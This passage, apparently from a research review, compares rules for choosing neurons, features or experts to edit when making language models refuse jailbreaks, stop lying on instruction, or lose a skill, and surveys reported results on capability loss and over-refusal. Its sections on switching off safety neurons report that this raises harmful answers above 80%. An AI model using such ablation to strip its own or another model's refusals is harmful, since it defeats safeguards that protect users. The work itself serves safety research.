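Shivam and colleagues describe the results as relatively stable across λ, which is true with 48 or more features, but with 20 or 30 the edit worked only at λ = 1. The formula suggests that a small budget with a weak penalty may go entirely to features that are always active. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 on every prompt has a spread of zero, so at λ = 0.1 its score is 4.5 divided by a tiny number, which puts it at the top of the ranking. At λ = 1 its score is zero. Editing such features would achieve nothing here, because the method moves activations toward their average on other prompts, and these features are already at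 that average. The test covers one person and one image model, so it gives no reason to expect the same threshold of 48 features elsewhere.

### Dividing by general use

A ratio compares T and f proportionally:

score = T / (f + ε)

With ε = 0.01, the ratio gives A, B, C and D scores of about 1.1, 10, 20 and 2.3. The researcher again edits B and C, but C now ranks first. If the researcher could edit only one unit, they would choose C using the ratio but B using subtraction with λ = 2.

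A ratio can rank a unit highly just because it is almost never active on the reference set. Editing a fifth unit, E, with T = 0.02 and f = 0, would hardly affect the target behaviour. At ε = 0.01, E scores 2.0 and stays out of the selection, but at ε = 0.001 it scores 20 and ranks above B, which scores 11.8. A large ε weakens the penalty instead. At ε = 1, the researcher edits B and D, the same pair as with λ = 0.5. So ε affects which units the researcher edits, even when a paper introduces it only for numerical stability.

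Using the ratio as a filter avoids the problem with E. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) requires each feature's ratio to reach a threshold, then ranks the remaining features by target score alone. In the example with ε = 0.01, a threshold of 2 admits B, C, D and E, and the researcher edits D and B. A threshold of 5 admits only B and C. Ashuach and colleagues reverse the order. They take the features with the largest count difference, then drop those with a low ratio of total activations. They don't replace the dropped features, so the number of features selected can fall below the budget.

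The score T − λf is positive exactly when T/f is greater than λ, so subtraction with a cutoff of zero selects the same units as a ratio with a cutoff of λ. The two scores can rank those units differently because subtraction depends on absolute amounts. For any λ below 5, subtraction ranks a unit with T = 0.60 and f = 0.05 above one with T = 0.40 and f = 0.01, whereas the ratio ranks the second unit higher (40 versus 12).

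A logarithmic weight offers another kind of proportional penalty. It comes from text search, where a word such as "the" appears in nearly every document and therefore says little about any of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Karen Spärck Jones, who in 1972 proposed *inverse document frequency*, the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. Applied to units, it gives

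score = T × log(1/f)

With natural logarithms, A, B, C and D score 0.20, 1.80, 1.84 and 0.84, so the researcher edits C and B. A unit that is active on every token scores zero, however high its T. Halving f adds the same amount to the weight whether f falls from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The formula is infinite at f = 0, so in practice it needs a small constant, whose size again affects where nearly silent units rank.

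Evidence for this weight on sparse autoencoder features comes from search and matching, not from editing. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), a feature for "definitions and concept distinctions in text" dominated the description of a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s. After the weighting, a feature for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 ranked first. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match mathematical statements across formal languages, with tests on Gemma-2-9B and other models. Without the weighting, features did worse than the model's ordinary internal vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons. On most tasks, weighting the coordinates of those vectors also did worse than weighting features. If each coordinate serves many unrelated purposes, its overall frequency may be a poor guide to any one of them. Frequency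 penalties on polysemantic neurons would then have the same problem.

### What each rule gives up

The table compares the rules on the four original units. The "general use" column adds up the frequencies of the edited units.

| Rule | Units edited | Total T | T given up | General use | General use avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | A, D | 1.60 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Subtraction, λ = 0.5 | B, D | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
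| Subtraction, λ = 2 | B, C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Cut-off at 0.10 | B, C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Ratio, ε = 0.01 | C, B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Logarithmic weight | C, B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.04 |

Replacing A with B lowers the target score by 0.30 and general use by 0.75. Replacing D with C lowers the target score by another 0.30 but general use by only 0.29. Whether the second replacement is worthwhile depends on how much damage editing D would do, which we can't determine from its frequency alone. The totals are also accurate only if the effects of editing two units add up, and other units may compensate for an edit.

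Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, compared several of these rules on real models. They wanted models to stop lying when a prompt orders them to. Their target set held questions with an order to answer falsely, and their reference set held the same questions with an order to answer truthfully. They scored single weights:

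score = |W| × (activity on lying prompts − λ × activity on truthful prompts)

Activity is the size of the input that the weight multiplies, averaged over prompts. The researchers usually set λ to about 2.7, so a weight had a positive score only if its input was at least 2.7 times as active on lying prompts. They then weakened, deleted or reversed the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix. The table gives the average share of honest answers on LIARS' BENCH, where the system prompt orders the model to deceive the user. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini (3.8B), Falcon3-3B, OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B.

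| Rule | Honest answers | Models with no usable edit |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, λ ≈ 2.7 | 85.0% | 0 |
| Ratio with the same boundary | 85.5% | 0 |
| Subtraction, λ ≈ 1.7 | 79.5% | 1 |
| Subtraction, λ = 5 | 71.3% | 1 |
| Difference divided by its spread across prompts, no λ | 66.3% | 2 |

If an edit failed a check, for example by raising perplexity by more than 15%, it was unusable and the unedited model took its place in the average. Subtraction and the ratio did equally well once they shared a boundary, and moving that boundary in either direction made the results worse. The strength of the penalty therefore mattered more than whether the formula used subtraction or a ratio. These results call for some caution because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had selected the prompts for each model with λ at 2.7, which favours that value.

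Set difference did worse than the graded score, which gave 13.6 points more honest answers on average in a matched comparison on four models. The two rules selected almost entirely different weights, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.04. Ranking weights without the contrast, by their size and their activity on one set of prompts alone, was far more damaging and multiplied perplexity by between 2 and 600,000.

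However, the contrast did not protect every general ability. With the edits chosen for LIARS' BENCH, MMLU accuracy fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts on which the models followed simple formatting instructions fell by 6.2 points. This is probably because the reference set contained only truthful versions of the same short questions, so a weight that matters for chemistry or for formatting a list would lose rank only if it was also active on those questions.

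### Counting tokens or prompts

The value of f in a frequency penalty depends on how the researcher counts. Ashuach and colleagues count tokens. *Look Before You Steer* counts a feature as active on a prompt if it is active on any token in it, and *Neuron Specialization* (2024), a study of machine translation, does the same for neurons and sentences.

The gap between the two counts grows with the length of the prompt. If a unit is active on a share f of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that a prompt of n tokens activates it is

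1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Unit C, with f = 0.01 per token, would be active on 18% of 20-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts. It therefore passes a 0.10 cut-off if frequency is measured per token but fails if it is measured per prompt. Measuring per prompt can also create a false contrast when the two sets differ in prompt length. If the target prompts had 200 tokens and the reference prompts had 20, C's frequency would be 68 percentage points higher on the target set, even though its per-token frequency is the same in both.

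Sums of activation strength also depend on text length. In the lying experiment, the target questions had 14 to 19 tokens and the reference questions had 12. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues calculated that length alone could multiply the activity ratio by at most 1.26, well below their boundary of 2.7.

Counting by token avoids this distortion but can miss a brief response. *NeST* (2026) points out that a prompt may trigger safety behaviour at only a few tokens, such as those that state the harmful intent, and that averaging over all tokens could dilute the signal. A researcher could reasonably count by token on the reference set, to measure how much ordinary text an edit would disturb, and use the token with the strongest response in each prompt on the target set. T and f would then be on different scales, and λ would have to account for that.

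### When does a gated neuron count as active?

For ReLU neurons and many sparse autoencoder features, "active" can mean above zero, as it does for Ashuach and colleagues. For gated neurons, the frequency depends largely on the threshold. A hypothetical gated neuron might have activations of 0.01, −0.02, 0.03, −0.15, 0.04, 0.12, −0.01, 0.02, 0.2 and 3.0 on ten tokens. It is non-zero on all ten, above zero on seven, above 0.1 on three and above 1 on one, so its frequency could be anything from 10% to 100%.

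*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses a fixed threshold of 0.1 for all 98,304 neurons of the model it studies, but the scale of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. Halving a gated neuron's input weights outside the gate and doubling its output vector doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it halves the neuron's activations. The neuron then passes the threshold less often and looks less general.

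A relative threshold adapts to the range of activations in a model. *TopK Language Models* (2025) calculates each neuron's average activation for each token and sets the threshold at 70% of the 99.9th percentile of those averages. This counts only very strong responses, so a neuron that contributes moderately to nearly every token could appear to be rare. Multiplying the activation by the length of the neuron's output vector instead cancels the arbitrary scale. Shi, Shen and colleagues do this in their importance score, but they average the activations before taking the absolute value. A neuron that alternates between +3 and −3 on ordinary inputs would average zero and stay off the reference list, although it changes the stream every time.

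A low f protects ordinary text if the researcher zeroes the unit, but not if they clamp it to a high value, because clamping affects every token. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar problem with edits that remove everything along a feature's direction. Suppose the target text has a component of +1 along the direction and the reference text has a component of −2. ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the feature looks inactive on the reference text. But removing the direction takes away a component twice as large from the reference text as from the target text.

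The paper found this reversal in practice. It tested three selections of highly ranked features on 16 new texts from each set. All three were more active on the target texts. But for two of them, the reference texts had more energy along the features' directions, so removing those directions would have disturbed the reference texts more than the target texts.

### Which text, and how much of it

A unit can lose rank only for uses that appear in the reference set. In *CRISP*, the target texts concern virology and the reference texts concern general biology. Comparing them is a good way to find features specific to dangerous viruses, but it reveals little about whether those features are also used for other subjects. Two of the features selected in Gemma-2-2B had automatic labels about flowers and financial crises. Closer inspection showed that the "flower" feature was also active on text about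 viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. Biology abstracts seldom discuss financial crises, so any use of the latter feature for that subject could hardly have lowered its rank.

Averaging over a broad corpus can hide a specialised use. Suppose 5% of the reference tokens are computer code, and a neuron is active on half of those tokens and on nothing else. Its overall frequency is 0.025, which is below a cut-off of 0.10, but deleting it would disturb half of all code tokens. Calculating f separately for code, dialogue, each language and so on, and then using the highest value, would give this neuron an f of 0.5, which is above the cut-off.

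The size of the sample limits how finely a researcher can distinguish units. If the N observations are independent, the standard error of an estimated frequency is

√(f(1 − f)/N)

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures each feature at the last token of 2,048 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It counts a feature as active if its activation exceeds 0.000001, and drops features that are almost never or almost always active. A frequency of 10% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 2,048 observations, but 6 points with 25, which is too imprecise for a cut-off of 10%. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so a frequency estimated from a million tokens in a few documents is less precise than the standard error formula implies.

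Rare units are the hardest to estimate. A feature that is active once in 2,048 tokens on average has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of that size. Missing it barely changes a subtractive score but can greatly change a ratio or a logarithmic weight.

Small samples also affect the target side of the score. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built selections from two separate sets of 25 prompts, the selections shared only 49% to 58% of the weights with positive scores. Selections based on 200 pairs were reproducible. In Llama-3.1-8B, using the larger sample led to fewer honest answers (85.4% instead of 93.5%) but halved the loss of MMLU accuracy.

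### Ranking within layers or across the model

The researcher must also decide which units to rank against each other. Shi, Shen and colleagues take 3% of neurons from every layer, even if a layer has little to do with safety. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take 4% of the weights from every matrix, although only 0.1% to 0.8% of weights had positive scores, so the rest of the selected weights had scores near zero. Editing only these near-zero weights left honesty at 65.1%, close to the level of the unedited models. These unnecessary edits did little harm, but they could do much more if the extra units were general-purpose ones.

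A single ranking across the model selects the highest-scoring units in any layer, but it can favour layers whose activations are simply larger. Suppose one neuron scores 3 in a layer with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 12 in a layer with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The second neuron has the higher raw score, but it is only half a standard deviation above its layer's mean, while the first is four above. *NeST* standardises scores within each layer in this way and then applies one threshold, so it selects few neurons from a layer with few unusual ones. *Neuron Specialization* instead adds a layer's most frequently active neurons until they account for a chosen share of its activations, so the number selected can also vary between layers.

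Although frequencies always lie between 0 and 1, the same cut-off can affect layers very differently. If most neurons in one layer are active on 30% of tokens and most in another on 2%, a cut-off of 0.10 would rule out nearly all of the first layer and almost none of the second. A cut-off relative to each layer would keep candidates in both, but it would also admit units that are active on a much larger share of ordinary text.

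## Do safety edits cost less when general-purpose units are spared?

Sparing general-purpose units rules out some units that would help change the target behaviour, so it is only worthwhile if it reduces capability loss. The cleanest test would be to make the same edit twice with equally many units, once excluding general-purpose units and once not. Developers of safety methods rarely report this comparison. They usually compare a complete method with its rivals, which also differ in how many units they edit, how strongly, and on which requests.

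### How Tripwire selects and clamps neurons

In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built an explicit filter for general use into a defence against jailbreaks. They worked with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. They treated the two values that a gated neuron multiplies together as separate neurons, so Qwen2.5-7B has 1,060,864 candidates, twice its usual neuron count.

Each candidate neuron's activation was recorded at the last token of 600 prompts: 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, 200 everyday instructions from Alpaca and 200 exam questions from MMLU. The neuron's average activations on these three sets are μh, μs and μu, respectively. The first step keeps only neurons that are more active on average on harmful requests than on everyday instructions (μh > μs).

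The second step removes neurons whose difference could be due to chance. Welch's t-test compares the difference with the spread of the 200 values on each side:

t = (μh − μs) / √(sh²/200 + ss²/200)

Here sh and ss are the standard deviations on harmful and everyday prompts. With a million tests, a 5% threshold for each could admit tens of thousands of irrelevant neurons, so Zhao, Li and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the neurons with the k smallest p-values. Under its assumptions, on average at most 5% of the neurons it keeps are false discoveries.

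This step does little to protect general ability. A neuron that responds to the blunt wording of HarmBench requests would count as a true discovery regardless of what else it does. The test also removes few neurons because, as Zhao, Li and colleagues note, almost every neuron shows a statistical difference between harmful and everyday prompts.

The filter for general use comes third:

ρ = (μu − μs) / (μh − μs)

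A neuron's ρ is 0 if it is as active on exam questions as on everyday instructions, and 1 if it is as active on exam questions as on harmful requests. The method drops neurons with ρ above 0.5. For example, suppose a neuron's activity averages 1 on everyday instructions and 5 on harmful requests. The method keeps the neuron if it averages 2 on exam questions, which gives a ρ of 0.25, but drops it if it averages 4, which gives a ρ of 0.75.

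The last step ranks the remaining neurons by the probability that a random harmful prompt activates them more than a random everyday one. Tripwire selects the top 1,000 or 2,500 neurons across the whole model, or 2,000 or 5,000 in Qwen2.5-32B, and clamps each one to μh at every token. This is meant to give the model a constant internal signal that the request is harmful, which should trigger the refusals it learned in safety training. Developers can also make the clamp permanent by setting each selected neuron's input weights to zero and adding μh as a constant.

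### What the specificity ratio leaves in

The ratio ρ does not measure how much a model uses a neuron. A neuron whose activation averages 50 on everyday instructions, 50 on exam questions and 52 on harmful requests has a ρ of zero, so it passes even though it is strongly active on all three. A frequency penalty would lower its ranking. The ratio also does not reflect the neuron's activity in computer code or in the middle of a sentence, because μu covers only the last token of exam questions.

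The ratio also fits awkwardly with the clamp. Rearranging the formula gives

μh − μu = (1 − ρ)(μh − μs)

The left side is how far the clamp moves a neuron from its average on exam questions. For a given gap between harmful and everyday prompts, a lower ρ means a larger move. In the example above, the clamp would move the rejected neuron by 1, from 4 to 5, and the accepted one by 3, from 2 to 5.

There is still good reason to prefer the second neuron, because a high activation there points to a harmful request, while in the first neuron it could equally mean an exam question. Clamping the first neuron may also erase information carried by how its activation varies between exam questions. But the filter mainly checks what a neuron signals and does not limit how much the edit disturbs ordinary text.

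### Fewer neurons or better ones?

Zhao, Li and colleagues compared their selection method with a common alternative that uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained separately in each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The alternative selects the neurons that have unusually large positive or negative weights in the probe. The researchers clamped each selection of neurons on every request and measured ability with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers are graded out of ten by another model, here GPT-5.4. They averaged attack success over four jailbreak methods.

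| Model and selection | Neurons clamped | Attack success | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unedited | 0 | 43.0% | 4.94 | 0% |
| Probe | 3,589 | 3.3% | 4.23 | 8.8% |
| Tripwire, small | 1,001 | 6.3% | 4.70 | 2.0% |
| Tripwire, large | 2,503 | 0.8% | 4.31 | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 0 | 33.1% | 6.60 | 0% |
| Probe | 10,811 | 0.1% | 4.08 | 50.0% |
| Tripwire, small | 1,000 | 1.1% | 5.22 | 8.8% |
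| Tripwire, large | 2,500 | 0.3% | 4.85 | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 0 | 24.1% | 7.40 | 0% |
| Probe | 9,664 | 2.6% | 5.50 | 12.5% |
| Tripwire, small | 1,000 | 5.3% | 7.02 | 8.0% |
| Tripwire, large | 2,502 | 1.7% | 5.87 | 12.5% |

Tripwire clearly does better as a whole. In Llama-3.1-8B, clamping the 1,000 neurons it selected blocked nearly as many attacks as clamping the 10,811 chosen by the probe, and left the MT-Bench score at 5.22 instead of 4.08. Zhao, Li and colleagues credit this to their control of false discoveries and their specificity filter. The comparison can't confirm that, because the probe's lists are up to eleven times as long, rank neurons differently, and include neurons that are less active on harmful requests. Running Tripwire without ρ, on the same number of neurons, would have isolated the filter's effect, but the researchers don't report doing this.

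The numbers of neurons the two methods edited were closest in Llama-2-7B, at 2,503 and 3,589. In that model, the difference in MT-Bench scores nearly disappeared (4.31 and 4.23), and Tripwire's selection refused more harmless requests. But it also blocked more attacks, so it still used its neurons more effectively.

Clamping Tripwire's neurons caused a larger loss of ability per neuron than clamping the probe's in all three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MT-Bench score fell by 1.38 points per thousand neurons with Tripwire's small selection and by 0.23 with the probe's. These losses need not add up neuron by neuron, but the pattern suggests that Tripwire preserves ability because it needs fewer neurons, rather than because it finds ones that matter little to ordinary text.

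### The clamp without its detector

The losses that Zhao, Li and colleagues emphasise are much smaller, between 0.5% and 5.3% of the MT-Bench score. They come from a version with a detector, which uses the selected neurons to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The clamp applies only to requests flagged as harmful, and the unedited model handles the rest. The next table compares this version with the permanent edit at the large budget, with the share of harmless requests refused in brackets.

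| Model | Unedited | Clamped when flagged | Clamped always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.94 | 4.68 (2.5%) | 4.31 (15.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.60 | 6.48 (3.1%) | 4.84 (31.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.40 | 7.36 (3.8%) | 5.86 (12.5%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.23 | 8.14 (3.8%) | 7.45 (17.5%) |

The versions with and without the detector clamp the same neurons, so the detector accounts for the difference. Without it, the models lost between 9% and 27% of their score. Zhao, Li and colleagues added the detector because some of the selected neurons may still serve general ability.

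Part of the loss is probably over-refusal rather than damaged skill, since refusals score poorly on MT-Bench. A permanent clamp signals that every request is harmful, so it should increase refusals even if the model used none of the clamped neurons for ordinary text. Because the MT-Bench score mixes the two effects, it is a poor test of whether the filter found neurons without general uses.

Methods other than careful selection can also limit the damage. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested DELMAN, which changes a small set of weights and penalises the resulting KL divergence. In Llama-3.1-8B, it kept the MT-Bench score at 5.78 and let 3.3% of attacks succeed. Tripwire's permanent edit scored 5.10 at the small budget, with 1.1% of attacks succeeding.

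### Switching neurons off

Switching neurons off avoids a permanent harm signal. Shi, Shen and colleagues switched neurons off in Qwen3-VL-8B, one of three vision-language models in which they removed general neurons from the set of safety neurons. Their reference set held 1,000 harmless questions about images in each of ten languages. As a control, they switched off random neurons from the same layers. The table shows attack success when the danger lies mainly in the image or mainly in the text, and accuracy on MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and MM-Vet (questions about images).

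| Neurons switched off | Attack success, image | Attack success, text | MGSM | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% | 67.7 | 66.6 |
| Random | 26.1% | 20.7% | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Safety, general ones removed | 51.2% | 58.4% | 69.2 | 66.1 |

The edit badly weakened refusals and hardly affected either test of ability. But switching off random neurons affected the tests just as little, so the model can lose this many neurons without much effect on these tests. To show that leaving the general neurons off the list protected ability, the researchers would also have had to switch off every neuron on the original list, including the general ones.

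Results from SN-Tune, the 2025 method of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, hint at what such a test might show, although they come from different models. Here a neuron is any row or column of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer. The method selects a neuron if removing it changes the layer's output by more than a threshold for every harmful query in a collection. It uses no reference set, so it can also select general-purpose neurons. The researchers switched off about 0.5% of neurons and compared the result with switching off random neurons. Ability is the average of the MMLU and GSM8K scores.

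| Model | Harmful answers: unedited / random / safety | Ability: unedited / random / safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% / 6.0% / 87.2% | 36.5 / 35.6 / 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% / 21.9% / 82.8% | 70.6 / 68.4 / 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36.7% / 38.6% / 86.5% | 51.4 / 51.5 / 50.3 |

Switching off the unfiltered safety neurons lowered general-ability scores by only 0.8 to 1.2 points more than switching off random neurons did, so sparing the general-purpose ones would have preserved little more.

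This is surprising, because a neuron that helps the model parse any sentence should matter to every harmful query and so end up on the list of safety neurons. Many of the listed neurons do also matter on Wikipedia text. Apparently, a neuron can noticeably change a layer's output on ordinary text without being necessary for these two benchmarks. Other neurons may compensate for its loss, or the benchmarks may not test what it does.

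### Training only a few neurons

Most of these methods train the selected neurons instead of clamping or deleting them. Shi, Shen and colleagues trained their safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B, changing about 0.03% of the parameters, and trained the same share of random neurons for comparison. When the danger was in the image, attack success fell from 30.7% to 6.2% with safety neurons and to 7.7% with random ones. When it was in the text, attack success fell from 19.6% to 5.5% with safety neurons and to 7.3% with random ones. Training random neurons therefore achieved about 94% of the safety neurons' improvement for images and 87% for text. They report general ability only for the model with trained safety neurons, so their results don't show whether training random neurons would have preserved it equally well.

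They also compared their method with ordinary LoRA, which trained 0.11% of the parameters. The results depended on the model.

| Model | MM-Vet: unedited / LoRA / safety neurons | MGSM: unedited / LoRA / safety neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 55.2 / 46.8 / 54.0 | 67.7 / 67.1 / 66.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.1 / 30.0 / 51.0 | 59.5 / 48.0 / 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.6 / 66.7 / 67.5 | 67.7 / 69.4 / 69.4 |

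Restricting the training prevented a large loss of general ability in LLaVA and a smaller one in Llama. Qwen had no loss even without the restriction. Over-refusal also stayed low in Qwen, which refused 2% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions after training. But LoRA changed nearly four times as many parameters, so these results may come from the smaller edit rather than from excluding general neurons.

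SN-Tune suggests that a small edit can preserve general abilities without a filter to spare general-purpose units. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained the selected neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct once on 50 examples of refusals. The average attack success rate fell from 65.5% to 2.0%, while accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.3% on MMLU and from 63.2% to 69.6% on GSM8K.

However, training equally few neurons for longer destroyed the model's abilities. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on three tests was 29.8% before the edit and 31.6% after one pass through the examples. After three passes, it was at most 6.8%, even at a tenth of the usual learning rate. After ten, both accuracy and the rate of harmful answers were zero, because the model could no longer answer anything. Training few neurons therefore doesn't guarantee that abilities survive, and how far the training moves those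 neurons matters at least as much as how many are trained.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also come closest to testing a filter directly. Their variant, RSN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons that are not important on Wikipedia text. They applied RSN-Tune and the original method to two models, then trained the models on GSM8K.

| Model and method | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no safety tuning | 26.5% | 41% |
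| SN-Tune | 27.2% | 38% |
| RSN-Tune | 26.2% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, no safety tuning | 63.4% | 79% |
| SN-Tune | 61.8% | 72% |
| RSN-Tune | 63.2% | 41% |

The filter barely changed mathematics accuracy, which was one point lower in Llama and 1.4 points higher in Mistral. Its benefit was that more of the safety tuning survived the later training. That is a good reason to filter, but it does not show that filtering protects general abilities. The models were also trained on GSM8K before being tested on it, so their accuracy is weak evidence about abilities that the training did not practise.

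### A sparse edit that still costs ability

If editing few neurons were enough to preserve ability, *NeST* should show almost no loss, because it changes less than 0.1% of the average model's weights. It selects neurons with a probe but doesn't separately filter out those that serve general uses. It then groups the selected neurons by similar activations and trains one shared update for each group. Across ten text models of roughly 1 to 15 billion parameters, it trained an average of 0.4 million parameters. Applying each update to a whole group changed about 5.3 million weights.

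The edit lowered average attack success from 44.5% to 1.1%, about the same as retraining every weight (1.0%). Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC (a test of school science), and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. Even a very sparse edit can therefore lower scores on general tests by four or five points. The researchers don't report these scores for full retraining or LoRA, so it is unclear whether a less sparse edit would have lowered them more or less.

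They also measured over-refusal, which was 0.9% on 500 harmless prompts. Those prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples, and such questions rarely look like harmful requests. MT-Bench and XSTest are harder tests of over-refusal.

Neither NeST nor SN-Tune has a filter to spare general-purpose units, yet only NeST lowered scores on ARC and MMLU, so the missing filter can't explain the difference. The methods differ far more in how much they train, since NeST makes five passes through about 19,000 examples and SN-Tune makes one pass through 50. In the NeST paper's tests of SN-Tune on ten models with harder jailbreaks, average attack success was 50.4%, higher than in the unedited models. That version of SN-Tune may not match the original in every setting, but the result raises the possibility that SN-Tune preserves ability partly because it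 changes the model less. A method that barely changes the target behaviour can easily look specific, so comparisons of capability loss are most informative when both edits achieve the same safety.

### Choosing experts by frequency

In mixture-of-experts models, the router's choices give each expert a natural activation frequency. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, scored each expert by

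frequency on jailbreaks that succeeded − frequency on the same requests in plain form, which the model refused

This is a subtractive score with λ = 1, but its reference set is refused requests rather than ordinary text. An expert active on 95% of both sets scores zero, so the rule leaves out some general-purpose experts. But an expert active on 90% of jailbreaks and 60% of refused requests scores highly, even if it is just as active on everything else.

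The method first freezes the router and trains the selected experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to send jailbreaks to the same experts as plain requests. Liang and colleagues found the best balance of safety and ability when they selected roughly 10% to 15% of experts per layer. The table shows two models trained against three kinds of jailbreak at once.

| Measure | OLMoE-1B-7B, before / after | Qwen3-30B-A3B, before / after |
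|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to jailbreaks, range over three attacks | 10–47% / 98–100% | 4–9% / 100% |
| MMLU | 38% / 42% | 74% / 81% |
| GSM8K | 62% / 71% | 94% / 92% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 17% / 24% | 5% / 24% |

Knowledge and mathematical ability held up well, but Qwen3 became almost five times as likely to refuse a harmless question. Retraining all the weights was much worse, with over-refusal between 50% and 97%. Training randomly chosen experts instead of the selected ones reduced general ability and increased over-refusal. This comparison is the most direct evidence here that the choice of units affects capability loss.

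It is less clear that the selection worked because the chosen experts were specialised. In OLMoE, the selection changed from batch to batch and covered 234 to 265 of the model's 1,024 experts over a whole training run. Between 86% and 96% of these were in the first four layers, which have only 256 experts in total. The method must therefore have trained at least 200 of those 256 at some point, including any general-purpose ones among them, while leaving most later layers alone. Random selection would normally spread the training over all 16 layers, so it could have given worse results because later layers are more easily damaged, rather than because the frequency score avoids general-purpose experts.

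Editing experts also causes side effects in a way that editing neurons in ordinary models does not. Training an expert changes the vectors that later routers receive, so those routers can send more harmless requests to experts that have learned to refuse. When Liang and colleagues skipped the router training in one OLMoE experiment, over-refusal rose by 12 percentage points. How often routers chose an expert before the edit can't predict this effect, because the edit changes how often they choose it.

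### Training the experts that run on every token

Shared experts, the general-purpose experts that run on every token, would exceed any frequency cut-off and score zero under a logarithmic weight. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) trained only these experts, reasoning that an attacker who manipulates the router can't avoid an expert that always runs.

SEAL adds LoRA updates to these experts and trains them with direct preference optimisation on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The updates amount to 0.06% to 0.25% of the model's parameters. In the table, general ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness.

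| Model | Attack success, plain requests: before / after | Attack success, jailbreaks: before / after | General ability: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (14.3B) | 27.5% / 15.6% | 66.4% / 57.5% | 49.9 / 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% / 8.5% | 70.1% / 46.8% | 43.9 / 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 20.7% / 2.4% | 53.6% / 33.8% | 61.5 / 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% / 1.1% | 31.9% / 24.0% | 69.6 / 69.2 |

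Training the most general experts in these models lowered general ability by at most 0.7 points. The edit was less effective against jailbreaks than Liang and colleagues' edit, and a stronger version might lower general ability more. The five tests don't measure over-refusal, the main side effect Liang and colleagues saw with their own method.

A variant called SEAL++ penalises changes to the existing safety neurons inside the always-active experts. These neurons, typically 1% to 3% of the total, are the kind that SN-Tune and NeST train. Jailbreak success was within 1.2 points of the simpler version's in all four models, and general ability fell by at most 1.4 points. In these experiments, a light update improved safety with little loss of general ability even when it largely avoided the safety neurons and changed units that process every token.

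Clamping a general-purpose unit is riskier than training it, because a clamped unit no longer responds differently to different inputs. Training can change how the unit responds to harmful requests while leaving most of its other responses nearly unchanged. Sparing general-purpose units should therefore matter more for clamping and deletion than for light training.

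## Can a skill or a body of knowledge be removed this way?

Some developers want a model to lose an ability, such as writing code or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, rather than keep the ability and refuse to use it. They usually try to do this by deleting units. A skill probably depends on more of the network than refusal does, so the deletion can do more damage if the deleted units include general-purpose ones.

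### Pruning by a ratio

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to delete one skill from a language model and keep the rest. They chose coding because it is a powerful skill with good datasets and little risk in research. Their target set was code from GitHub, and their reference set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of its code filtered out. Their method, *selective pruning*, measures a neuron's importance on each set in one of four ways:

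- its activation frequency, counting any activation above zero
- its average absolute activation
- its root-mean-square activation, which gives large values more weight
- the standard deviation of its activation

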